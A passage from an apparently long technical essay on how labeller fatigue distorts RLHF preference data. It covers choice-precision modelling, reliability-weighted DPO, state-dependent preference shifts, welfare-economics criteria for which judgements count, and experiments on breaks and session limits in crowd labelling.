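With two contexts, the learner can estimate the ratio of the βs. Suppose people choose A over B 88% of the time when rested and 62% when tired. The log-odds are about 2 and 0.5, so β when tired is about a quarter of β when rested. But a reward gap of 2 between A and B with βs of 1 and 0.25 fits exactly as well as a gap of 1 with βs of 2 and 0.5. Setting β = 1 for a reference context, such as the first hour of a daytime shift, fixes the scale for every other β.

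The ratio can be estimated only if the contexts share some comparisons. If tired labellers saw only pairs that nobody judged while rested, 62% agreement could mean low precision or two answers of similar quality. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for labellers who each have their own β. The data determine the scores and the βs, apart from the scale, the sign and a constant added to every score, if comparisons link all the items and shared comparisons of items with unequal scores link all the labellers. For contexts, this means that some pairs with a clear difference need judgements from both rested and tired people. In practice, a neural reward model also helps by generalising from one pair to similar ones, but the proof doesn't cover that.

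The formula also assumes everyone would give the answers the same scores. If two thirds of rested labellers prefer A by 2 points and the rest prefer B by 2 points, A again gets about 62% of the choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify how preferences differ between people, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers. A low estimate of β is therefore weak evidence of fatigue unless the same people choose more consistently in another context.

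### Correcting the likelihood or weighting the loss

Once the learner has an estimate of β for tired labels, it can use it in two ways that are easy to confuse:

- put β inside the likelihood, so that each comparison has the loss −ln σ(β(c) · (r_chosen − r_rejected))
- leave the likelihood alone and multiply the loss by a weight, giving −w(c) · ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Both reduce the influence of labels from tired people, but they generally give different scores. Suppose many people compare A and B, and A's true score is 2 higher than B's. Half of them are rested (β = 1) and choose A 88.1% of the time, while the other half are tired (β = 0.25) and choose A 62.2% of the time.

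| How the learner treats tired labels | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| Counts them like rested labels | 1.11 |
| Multiplies their loss by 0.25 | 1.58 |
| Discards them | 2.00 |
| Puts β = 0.25 inside the likelihood | 2.00 |

Pooling gives A 75.2% of the choices, which corresponds to a gap of 1.11. Weighting the tired labels by 0.25 raises A's share to 82.9% and the gap to 1.58. In both cases the learner treats the tired labellers' 62% as evidence that the gap is 0.5, so its estimate falls between 0.5 and 2. With β inside the likelihood, a gap of 2 predicts 88.1% for rested people and 62.2% for tired ones, which matches both groups' choices.

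The difference comes from the slope of the loss. Suppose the fitted gap is 2. Under weighting, each tired choice of A raises the gap with a slope of 0.03 and each tired choice of B lowers it with a slope of 0.22, so the gap shrinks when 62% choose A. With β in the likelihood, the slopes are 0.09 and 0.16, and their effects cancel when 62% choose A.

The log-odds vote weights for tasks with a right answer don't have this problem. They come from the likelihood itself, and the learner uses them to work out which answer is true, not how much better it is.

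Discarding the tired labels also gives a gap of 2, and in this example it loses little information. The information a comparison gives about the gap is β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing A. By this measure, a tired label carries 14% as much information as a rested one, so keeping the tired labels adds only 14% to the information from the rested ones. If β were 0.5 for the tired labels, each would carry 47% as much information as a rested one, and discarding them would waste useful data.

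When a developer is unsure how much precision falls, guessing β too low does less harm here than guessing it too high. If the true value is 0.25, a learner that uses 0.5 fits a gap of 1.68, while one that uses 0.1 fits a gap of 2.07.

### When shrinkage changes the ranking

If every pair has the same mix of rested and tired labels, pooling shrinks the estimated score gap between the two answers in each pair. With half the labels tired, true gaps of 1, 2 and 4 become 0.60, 1.11 and 1.79. The better answer in each pair still scores higher. If every gap instead shrank by the same factor, the ranking of all the answers would be unchanged. The effect on the chatbot would be the same as that of a stronger KL penalty, and its developers could compensate by lowering the penalty.

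Uneven shrinkage is harder to undo. Suppose labellers do short chat prompts first and leave long technical ones until the end of the shift. The chat prompts test friendliness, which is worth 1 point, and the technical prompts test accuracy, which is worth 2. If β is 1 for the chat prompts and 0.25 for the technical ones, a standard reward model learns that friendliness is worth 1 point and accuracy 0.5. If the two qualities add up, an accurate but curt answer should beat a friendly but wrong one by 1 point. The reward model instead prefers the friendly answer by 0.5, even though the tired labellers' errors were random and did not favour friendliness.

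If tired people had labelled half of each kind of prompt, accuracy would be worth 1.11 and friendliness 0.60, and the accurate answer would still win. The error comes from labelling different kinds of prompt at different times, so a developer should check whether prompt type and labelling time are related. Weighting doesn't help if tired people gave all the technical labels, because there are no labels from rested people to raise the estimate. The learner also can't estimate β for technical prompts from these data alone. It needs some technical comparisons from rested people, or an assumption that a β estimated from other prompts applies to technical ones.

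### Methods that learn or adjust β

Recent studies have let β vary between labellers and between comparisons, but they don't test hours worked or time of day. Hosseini and colleagues learned one β per labeller together with a reward model for simulated robots. The update for β multiplies the prediction error by the score gap, so pairs with a large gap are the most informative about β. A labeller who agrees with the current scores gets a higher β, one who chooses at random gets a β that moves towards zero, and one who consistently chooses the worse option gets a negative β, which reverses her labels.

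Negative values of β create a new ambiguity, because reversing the signs of all the scores and all the βs leaves the predictions unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues addressed this by starting every score at zero, so that the majority of labellers sets the direction. In simulations with three reliable labellers and one who chose at random, the model found the right direction in all 200 runs when scores started at zero, but in only 18% when they started at large random values. A model of fatigue can avoid the problem by keeping β positive.

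They then trained simulated robots with three reliable labellers and a fourth who tended to choose the worse clip. On a task of sweeping an object into a hole, the robot trained with their method succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% when it trained on the true reward. The standard method, which weights everyone equally, stayed near zero. When the fourth labeller chose at random instead, every method learned the task and their method's advantage was smaller. Random choice is closer to fatigue, so the larger gains in the first case are a poor guide to what a fatigue model could achieve.

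Hosseini and colleagues multiplied each labeller's loss by a weight, as well as including β in the likelihood. In a walking task with two reliable labellers, two random ones and one who reversed the scores, this method reached a return of about 950, while the version without the weight levelled off at about 550. The weight reduced the random labellers' influence while their βs were still falling towards zero. Once the βs are right, the weight need not distort the scores. In the example with a true gap of 2, each group's data already give an estimate of 2, so changing the groups' relative influence doesn't change the result.

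Using one β per labeller still means assuming she is equally precise all day, and Hosseini and colleagues leave context-dependent β to future work. They describe a 2025 method by Czempin and colleagues that lets a labeller's β depend on the situation she is judging, much as Yan and colleagues let reliability depend on the scan. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) groups labels by the values they reflect and learns a temperature for each group. Either approach could take hours worked as an input, though neither was designed for that.

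#### A β for each comparison

The closest published test of a β that changes from one label to the next concerns cognitive biases, such as judging a detailed story more probable than a simpler one that it implies. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, asked a language model to estimate the probability D that a person's choice reflected such a bias, and set

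β = σ(k · (θ − D)).

On the larger of their two datasets, with about 29,000 test cases, they used k = 30 and θ = 0.40. A choice with D = 0.3 gets β = 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 gets β = 0.05, so β nearly switches labels on or off. They put β inside the likelihood. They created the labels artificially, with three biased choices for every correct one.

The chatbot trained with these βs gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time on the larger dataset, up from 42.4% before training. With β fixed at 1, training on the same labels reduced accuracy to about 2%. Other fixed values gave similar results, as expected if a single β mainly rescales the scores. On the smaller dataset, which had only 21 test questions, accuracy was 49.2% with varying βs and 9–10% with fixed ones.

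In an ablation on the smaller dataset, accuracy was 9.4% when β depended only on whether the question was likely to provoke a bias, no better than the 9.9% with β = 1. Accuracy was 54.6% when β depended only on the chosen answer. A β that is the same for both possible choices can shrink a majority's preference but can't reverse it, and here the majority was wrong. A β based on the hour has the same limit, so it can correct for random errors but not for state bias.

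Making β depend on the choice removes that limit, but the formula is then no longer a probability model of how people choose. With a gap of 2 in favour of the unbiased answer, and βs of 1 for that choice and 0.05 for the biased one, the two probabilities are 0.88 and 0.48, which sum to 1.36. In effect, the language model's output determines which labels are trusted. The gains depended heavily on how often the language model recognised the bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for 21 kinds of bias that it recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's explicit choices risks paternalism.

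### Reliability-weighted preference optimisation

Other recent methods weight the loss. *DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) starts with weights based on model uncertainty and disagreement between predictions, then adjusts them to improve a reward model's performance on validation data. *Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (2025) uses expectation–maximisation to estimate the probability that each label is correct and weights training by that probability. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed results on estimating labellers' reliability for chatbot training.

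Their method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. In standard RLHF, the best possible policy π under a KL penalty of strength κ satisfies

r(q, y) = κ · ln(π(y|q)/π_ref(y|q)) + a constant for each prompt,

where q is the prompt, y is an answer and π_ref is the model before this training. The score of an answer is therefore κ times the log of how much more probable training has made it, plus a constant that cancels out when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss:

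−ln σ(κ · [ln(π(y_chosen|q)/π_ref(y_chosen|q)) − ln(π(y_rejected|q)/π_ref(y_rejected|q))]).

Minimising the loss makes chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones. Papers on DPO usually write κ as β, but this parameter is unrelated to choice precision.

Huang and colleagues add reliability in four steps.

1. *Estimate each labeller's error rates.* Every judgement becomes a vote for A, for B or for a tie. Dawid and Skene's procedure estimates a three-by-three confusion matrix for each labeller, and her reliability score is the average of the three probabilities of voting correctly.
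2. *Choose a label.* The most probable of the three categories becomes the label, and comparisons that come out as ties are dropped.
3. *Measure agreement.* Among labellers who picked a side, P is the share of the total reliability score that belongs to those who chose A. Consistency is s = 1 − H(P), where H is the entropy used earlier to measure information.
4. *Weight the loss.* The DPO loss for the comparison is multiplied by ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), with λ = 1 by default.

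If five equally reliable labellers all agree, s = 1 and the weight is 0.88. If they split three to two, s = 0.03 and the weight is 0.51, so the contested comparison keeps more than half the influence of the unanimous one. Reliability affects the weight only when labellers disagree. Five unreliable labellers who agree produce the same 0.88 as five reliable ones, and so does a single labeller of any reliability.

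They tested the method on two public datasets with several judgements per comparison, using only the ratings of helpfulness. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons from 227 labellers. The HelpSteer2 collection has 11,824 and doesn't identify its labellers, so Huang and colleagues used the six annotation indices in place of identities, and one "labeller" may be many people. They trained two small chatbots with DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO, and measured win rates against an older GPT-4 model, adjusted for answer length:

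| Dataset and method | Llama 3 8B, without → with reliability | Qwen2.5 7B, without → with reliability |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6% → 38.3% | 50.8% → 52.0% |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5% → 63.3% | 73.1% → 80.1% |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0% → 42.9% | 54.6% → 55.8% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8% → 31.8% | 44.3% → 46.4% |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6% → 40.3% | 31.0% → 38.5% |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7% → 38.8% | 47.6% → 48.2% |

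The correction improved 32 of 36 results, counting unadjusted win rates and a second benchmark of harder questions. Fifteen of the improvements were statistically significant, and ten of those were with SimPO, which did badly on HelpSteer2 without the correction. On HelpSteer2, Qwen's adjusted win rate was 49.1% before training and lower after training with every method.

Most of the benefit seems to come from cleaner labels. For Llama trained with DPO on MultiPref, the full method added 2.8 points to the adjusted win rate, and the version without loss weights added 1.9. Relabelling also raised the share of ties in MultiPref from 12% to 29%, and ties were left out of training. Training took 19% less time, which is about what one would expect from 19% fewer comparisons, though Huang and colleagues credit the method with making training more efficient. Dropping judgements that labellers had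 marked as unsure added only 0.5 points, so it matters which comparisons are dropped.

Huang and colleagues mention fatigue as a cause of noisy labels, but they give each labeller a single reliability score for all occasions. Adding context would require a time and a consistent labeller ID for every judgement, and a confusion matrix that changes with hours worked. MultiPref has only about 184 judgements per labeller, and Huang and colleagues traced most of the very low scores to people with few labels, so the learner would have to estimate the effect of fatigue from data pooled across labellers.

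The weight would also have to change, because the current formula would give a comparison the maximum weight if all its judges agreed, even if they were all tired. A more direct approach is to keep the individual judgements and replace κ in the DPO loss with κ·β(c) for each one, where β(c) is choice precision. A judgement made at β = 0.25 would then count as a less precise report of the same preference.

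## The view that fatigue changes what people prefer, not only how often they err

A lower choice precision β describes a tired labeller who has the same preferences as a rested one but follows them less closely. Fatigue might also change the preferences. A labeller who finds a two-line answer and a thorough one equally good when rested may come to prefer the two-line answer after eight hours of reading, and choose it every time. No value of β can represent this, because every β predicts an even split between two equally good answers.

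Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore let the scores themselves depend on the labeller's state s:

P(A beats B | s) = σ(r(A | s) − r(B | s)).

A standard reward model gives each answer only one score, so it fits the average of these probabilities across the labellers' states. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write mainly about lasting distress, not ordinary end-of-shift tiredness, but the algebra is the same for both.

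### How a shift survives averaging

Suppose labellers in their normal state prefer A to B with probability p₀, and a fraction f of the labels comes from people in a state that changes this probability by δ. The average is

(1 − f)·p₀ + f·(p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ.

The result doesn't depend on the number of labels. In one of their illustrations, f is 0.20 and δ is 0.15, so an even split becomes 53% for A. With 1,000 independent labels, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.56 and just includes the true value. With 100,000, it runs from 0.527 to 0.533, and the learner can infer with near certainty a preference that rested people don't have.

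A reward model that fits the 53% exactly scores A higher than B by ln(0.53/0.47) = 0.12, when the two scores should be equal. Policy training then magnifies the lead. Under a KL penalty of strength κ, the best policy multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.12/κ). At κ = 0.1 the factor is 3.3, so a chatbot that would otherwise have written the two answers equally often writes A 77% of the time. The factor is 1.13 at κ = 1 and 11 at κ = 0.05, and real training may stop well short of the best policy.

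Policy training magnifies genuine preferences too. If 60% of rested people prefer an answer, the factor at κ = 0.1 is 58, far more than this bias can produce. A shift of 0.03 reverses the order of two answers only when fewer than 53% of rested people favour the better one. The bias therefore matters most for qualities such as warmth or length, where many comparisons are close to ties and the same small shift could recur in all of them.

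The preferences of labellers who share a vendor, a schedule and the same upsetting material may also shift together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk measure this effect with a standard formula from survey statistics. If labellers work in clusters of n people and the correlation within a cluster is ρ, the number of independent opinions is the number of labellers divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With five sites of 200 labellers each and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 labellers who give one label each are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. Hiring more people at the same sites barely helps, because the number of independent opinions can never exceed 5/ρ, or 50.

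Correlation leaves the average shift at 0.03 but makes it harder to see, because the standard error on the preference probability rises from 0.016 to 0.07, more than twice the size of the shift. The usual quality checks won't reveal the shift, since people in the same state tend to agree. A reward model can also score well on held-out comparisons from the same workforce, because those labels contain the same bias.

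### A hypothesis and an audit plan

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data from preference raters. Their values for f, δ and ρ are illustrative, and nobody has measured ρ in this group. The evidence they cite comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where public reports describe repeated exposure to violent material, high daily volumes and little psychological support. Strain could reach preference data if vendors move people between that work and preference rating, or if the preference prompts concern abuse or self-harm. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk don't claim to know how often either happens.

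Proponents of this view predict that labellers under strain will favour answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them unconditionally, mirror the user's emotion and delay practical advice. To test this directly, researchers would need records that only companies hold, so they could check whether the preference grows as a labeller sees more distressing material. The hypothesis would be weaker if label distributions stayed stable over time after analysts controlled for topic, model version and changes to the instructions.

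The audit that outsiders can run looks for traces of the hypothesised bias in chatbots' answers. It uses 200 prompts, 50 in each of four groups: grief and abuse, loneliness, neutral questions, and borderline safety cases such as mentions of suicidal thoughts. Each model answers every prompt at least five times. Software then measures features such as how early the first validating sentence appears and the ratio of validating sentences to sentences that redirect the user to advice or help. The bias should appear mainly on prompts about distress, whereas training for a warmer tone should raise warmth about equally on all prompts.

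The planned pilot compares three versions of an open model, Tulu 3 8B: one from before preference training, one from after it, and one from after further training on checkable tasks. The pilot is meant to test the measurements, not the cause. It would provide little evidence about human labellers anyway, because GPT-4o rated the newly generated comparisons used in preference training.

### Weighting the shifted labels or subtracting the shift

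If shifted labels get a weight of w and the others a weight of 1, the shift in the average becomes δ · wf/(1 − f + wf). With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, starting from an even split:

| Weight on shifted labels | Their share of total weight | Shift in the average | Factor on the odds after policy training, κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.030 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 0.017 | 1.9 |
| 0.25 | 6% | 0.009 | 1.4 |
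| 0 | 0% | 0 | 1 |

Halving the weight removes less than half of the shift. Only a weight of zero removes all of it, and that requires identifying exactly which labels to drop. Suppose a quarter of all labels come late in a shift, and people in the shifted state give three fifths of these late labels and one fifteenth of the earlier ones, which again makes f = 0.20. Discarding every late label removes a quarter of the data and still leaves a shift of 0.010.

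If fatigue shifts people's preferences in the same direction, weighting feedback by agreement can even give tired raters more weight than rested ones, as can happen with any shared mistake. Two rested people who each choose A with probability 0.5 agree half the time, while two tired people who each choose A with probability 0.65 agree 54.5% of the time.

As with random errors, weighting can't help when every label for a type of prompt comes from people in the shifted state. This could happen if long runs of prompts about self-harm distress the labellers. The shift on those prompts would then be the full 0.15.

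Supporters of modelling can reply that the learner should estimate the shift and subtract it. One way is to add a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B | s) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ_s · (v_A − v_B)),

where v measures some quality of an answer, such as how much it validates the user's feelings, and γ_s is the extra appeal of that quality to people in state s. Suppose A is one unit more validating than B, and people choose A 50% of the time when rested and 65% when strained. The learner can fit both figures with equal scores, γ = 0 for rested people and γ = 0.62 for strained ones. The developer then trains the chatbot on r alone. The bias is gone, and the strained labels still provide information about everything else.

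As with β, this works only if people in both states judge similar pairs. The recorded context also has to identify some labels from people in their normal state. In the example with late labels, one in fifteen early labels was also shifted, so using them as the reference would leave about the same 0.010 in the scores. Finally, the developer has to choose the right v. If strain makes people favour validation but the formula includes only length, much of the shift will end up in r.

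The last assumption, that γ = 0 for rested people, is a value judgement because it makes their preferences the standard. Adding a constant k to every γ_s and subtracting k·v from each answer's score leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The data can therefore show that strained people like validation more than rested people do, by 0.62, but not which group likes it the right amount.

### Responses that may not be preferences at all

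Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences. They accept that richer noise models exist, with separate parameters for each labeller or item, but object that different kinds of bad response need different treatment. Their taxonomy has four types:

| Type | What produces the response | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but has to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
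| Constructed preference | The person forms a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The person misreads the task or the interface distorts the answer | Fix the task or screen labellers |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one | Train on it and represent disagreement |

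Fatigue could plausibly cause any of the first three. A tired labeller might stop caring which answer wins, judge by length because length is easiest to see, or miss a sentence. Reweighting suits the first case best. In the second, the labeller's choice still contains information about what they value, but the learner has to take the circumstances into account to interpret it.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two public datasets with 100-point scales. In PRISM, people rated chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms they rated how harmful a request was. When the same person rated two similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, answer and model were identical. One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the same neutral answer about whether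 Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These figures depend on their judgement. They considered whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it isn't surprising that they classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes.

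Their evidence that less consistent labellers lean in one direction is more relevant to state bias. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the labellers rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Removing the less consistent labellers changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency isn't symmetric noise. But they compared different people, so the result doesn't show that anyone becomes more lenient when their judgement is less stable. Part of the correlation could also arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. And the result doesn't link inconsistency to tiredness.

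They propose four measures of a labeller's consistency:

- *temporal*, the share of repeat items that get the same response on different occasions
- *framing*, the share that get the same response when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't
- *order*, the share of pairs that get the same response when the two answers swap places
- *cross-item*, the correlation between responses to different items about the same value.

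A developer could use the average or the lowest of these four scores as a single reliability score and multiply the labeller's loss by it. Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 would give a weight of 0.75 using the average or 0.6 using the lowest. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such weights would improve a reward model.

The proposed method gives each labeller one weight for all occasions, and consistency is a poor guide to state bias. Someone who works only nights and always prefers the short answer at night has a temporal consistency of 1, even if she would choose differently during the day. Someone who always prefers the thorough answer in the morning and the short one in the evening gives matching responses only half the time if the repeats are randomly timed. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a score near 0.5 as a likely sign of non-attitudes, but this labeller has two stable preferences.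 To find these preferences, a developer would have to compare repeats within each state as well as between states.

### Reinterpreting old feedback

A developer may not find out how fatigue changes judgement until years after collecting the labels. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski gives a general argument for planning for such discoveries. Nobody can write down a loss function that captures exactly what people want, and optimisation magnifies the difference. The usual remedy is a system that treats human values as uncertain and learns about them from feedback. But the rule for interpreting that feedback may also be wrong, which raises the same problem. Demski concludes that a learner shouldn't treat any piece of feedback as absolute. People should be able to say how sure they are, and the learner should be able to reinterpret their earlier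 feedback, because people also have systematic biases.

Suppose a learner assumes that labellers pick the better of two answers, one short and one thorough, 70% of the time. Each vote for the short answer multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.7/0.3, or 2.3, and ten independent votes multiply them by nearly 5,000. The developer later learns that all ten came from tired people, who pick the short answer 90% of the time when it is better and 80% of the time when it isn't. Each vote now multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and all ten together by 3.2. A tired person's vote for the thorough answer is more informative, because it doubles the odds that the thorough answer is better. Giving tired people's votes a lower weight couldn't produce this asymmetry, because it would reduce the influence of both kinds of vote equally.

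Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a narrower form of reinterpretation. They interpret evaluators' feedback by modelling what the evaluators believe an AI system did, since evaluators may misunderstand what it did in a complex task. The idea could apply to a tired labeller who skims an answer and misses a false claim. Her choice would then be good evidence about what she values, but only if it is treated as a judgment of the answer she thought she had read.

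Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, was not convinced by Demski's proposal that systems need to learn at every level. He doubted that people can give good feedback on abstract questions about how to learn from feedback, because they often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. He thought a method of interpretation might only need to be good enough. He also suspected that the standard model of noisy choice works well just because it makes feedback uncertain. That uncertainty may be enough to handle random errors, but not bias caused by a person's state. Demski acknowledged that his first formal design couldn't reinterpret feedback properly.

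Correcting for fatigue requires one revisable assumption about how choices relate to preferences in each context, and records that allow the developer to revise it. It doesn't require an endless series of levels. If the developer has kept only which answer was chosen and which was rejected, without the time or a labeller ID, nobody can later work out which votes came from tired people.

### Which judgement counts

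Even with perfect records, a developer would sometimes have to decide which of a labeller's preferences to train on. Suppose the labeller reads both answers carefully, and always prefers the thorough one at nine in the morning and the short one at five in the afternoon. Defining her reliability as how closely she follows her considered judgement helps only if her tired judgement doesn't count as considered.

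Economists have a similar problem when people's choices depend on circumstances. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) use the term "ancillary condition" for a circumstance that may affect a person's choice but shouldn't matter to someone judging what is good for that person, such as the time of the choice or the order of the options. They define one option as unambiguously better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. By this definition, neither the thorough nor the short answer is unambiguously better for the labeller, because she sometimes chooses each. The thorough answer would be unambiguously better if the short one contained an error and she rejected it at both times of day.

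Bernheim and Rangel discuss a person who chooses one option in advance and the other when the time comes. Some would trust the earlier choice because the person made it away from temptation. Others would trust the later one because people properly appreciate a reward only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices alone can't decide between these positions.

Asking the labeller which of her judgements should count doesn't settle the matter either. Whether she answers rested in the morning or tired in the evening, she will favour the judgements she made in that state. Bernheim and Rangel point out that a choice between choices is one more choice. Giving it special authority needs a further justification, and justifying it by another choice leads to an endless regress.

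They do accept one reason to disregard a choice: the person misunderstood what she was choosing between. She may have attended to only some of the options, forgotten a relevant fact or misjudged the consequences. They define a mistake as a choice made in such conditions that conflicts with choices made in better ones. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road. The visitors don't want to be hit by a car, so nobody needs to respect that choice as a preference.

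This criterion usefully separates tired labellers' mistakes from their preferences. If the labeller overlooked a false claim in the short answer, a developer can discount her choice without claiming to know what she wants better than she does. Bernheim and Rangel would accept simple evidence, such as her own statement that she missed the claim or a wrong answer to a test question. If she understood both answers and liked the short one better, the criterion gives no reason to discount her choice, even if she made it late at night, when tiredness makes mistakes more likely.

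The tired preference may also deserve to count in its own right, because users get tired too. A parent who asks about a child's fever at 2 a.m. may want three lines and no background. Bernheim and Rangel don't treat hunger as an ancillary condition, because it affects what an option is worth to the person who gets it. They distinguish conditions of experience, which remain when someone else makes the decision, from conditions of choice, which don't. By this test, the user's tiredness is a condition of experience and should affect which answer is best, while the labeller's tiredness is a condition of choice, because it disappears when the chatbot chooses.

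A tired labeller's preference for short answers is therefore poor evidence of what rested users want, but it may be good evidence of what tired users want. A developer who accepts this would make the scores depend on the user's state and use labels from tired people to estimate the scores for tired users, instead of removing the influence of those labels everywhere. This assumes that someone tired from comparing answers all day wants the same things as a parent woken in the night, which nobody in this debate has tested.

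Brevity is an easy case, because a user who gets too little can ask for more. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have a harder case in mind when they ask "whose preferences, in what state, define alignment?" Someone in distress may want a reply that only validates their feelings, and may understand exactly what they are getting. A week later, they may wish the reply had directed them to help. Neither judgement has to involve a mistake in Bernheim and Rangel's sense, so their criterion wouldn't rank one reply above the other. A developer who trains on the later judgement overrules a real wish, and would have to defend that decision by its effects on the user, not by calling the first judgement unreliable.

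## The view that labels should be collected differently rather than reweighted

The third view is that developers should change how they collect labels. Its main attraction is that a developer who gets most labels from rested people rarely has to decide what to do with labels from tired ones. Developers can schedule breaks, limit session length, vary the tasks, shuffle the items and ask for second labels on another day. None of these steps requires modeling anyone's state or deciding whether a tired person's choice was a mistake or a preference.

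Collecting labels differently can also reduce state bias, which weighting handles badly. A schedule that halves the share of labels given in a shifted state also halves the bias, without anyone having to identify the affected labels.

All this assumes that better schedules improve people's judgement, which researchers have tested less often than one might expect.

### Breaks, diversions and session limits

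*BanglaMemeX* (2026), a dataset of 3,000 Bangla memes, provides a recent example of a careful labelling schedule. Labellers worked six to seven hours a day in blocks of 45 to 50 minutes, with a compulsory break of 10 to 15 minutes after each block. They stopped after about 40 to 50 memes a day because they had reported in a trial phase that they became less attentive beyond that number. The block length is consistent with *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024), a test of a labelling tool in which people began to show signs of fatigue after an hour. The meme project used only one schedule, so it provides no evidence that this schedule works better than another.

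The best-known experiments on breaks took place on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013) gave workers at least an hour's worth of one of three tasks: rating Wikipedia articles, deciding whether to merge database entries, or making quick yes-or-no judgements of images. Some workers got breaks with a comic to read, others got a game that let them bet part of their earnings at fair odds, and a control group got no breaks. Each of the nine groups had 30 people, and pay was equal across conditions.

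The main outcome was how long people stayed. On the usual logarithmic scale for this kind of regression, the results correspond to these amounts of work relative to the control group:

| Task | With the game | With the comic |
|---|---|---|
| Rating Wikipedia articles | 3.0 times (p = 0.002) | 4.6 times (p < 0.001) |
| Merging database entries | 1.3 times (not significant) | 2.8 times (p = 0.006) |
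| Judging images | 0.5 times (p = 0.042) | 1.5 times (not significant) |

Accuracy on gold items improved slightly with breaks, but the improvement was not statistically significant, and groups of 30 are too small to detect a modest effect. Retention is also an odd target for a developer worried about fatigue, since people who stay longer give more of their labels late in a session.

Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues (2015) followed this up with what they called micro-diversions in *And Now for Something Completely Different*. According to a reader's published notes on the paper, about every ten minutes workers on the same three tasks got a dice game or an instalment of a story, which they could skip. Both diversions raised retention by about 20% in the Wikipedia task, but they did not affect accuracy. In a more recent preregistered experiment with 680 people, de Groot and Gadiraju (2024)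 found that customisable avatars that evolved as workers progressed through monotonous tasks could also keep them working longer.

These experiments used entertainment, so they are weak evidence about alternating between two kinds of labelling. Rzeszotarski and colleagues suspected that the game failed in the database task because it was too different from the work, and that people lost time getting back into the work. People could also lose time when they switch between labelling tasks.

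Research on short breaks in general has found similar results. *Give me a break!*, a meta-analysis published in 2022, found that breaks increased people's vigour by 0.36 standard deviations and reduced their fatigue by 0.35. Across 15 studies, performance improved by an average of 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.37. Results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a loss of 0.53 to a gain of 0.86. A developer can therefore justify short breaks because they help labellers feel better, but can't count on them to improve the labels.

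Feedback has done better in at least one set of tests. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* compared several recommended practices on a task of drawing boxes around objects in images. Only using gold items openly and giving workers periodic feedback on their accuracy improved quality. A refined version of this practice made the boxes 7% more accurate than the baseline. This approach is riskier for preferences, because feedback could teach labellers to copy the developer's taste.

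The case for strict session limits is weaker than the rules in some professions suggest. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) mentions regulations that require a break every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening and every 20 to 30 minutes in airport baggage security. It also describes a study in which one group of baggage screeners worked for 20 minutes at a time, while another worked for up to an hour and could take breaks when they wanted. Both groups detected the same share of simulated threats.

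Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed mammograms from more than a million women. Experts detected cancer equally well throughout runs of 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. They also raised fewer false alarms as each run went on, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. The recall rate rose again after a break, but stayed below its level at the start of the day. They therefore advise letting experts choose the length of their sessions. These experts set their own pace and could stop when they felt tired, which a labeller on a vendor's fixed shift may not be able to do.

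### Item order and the design of the task

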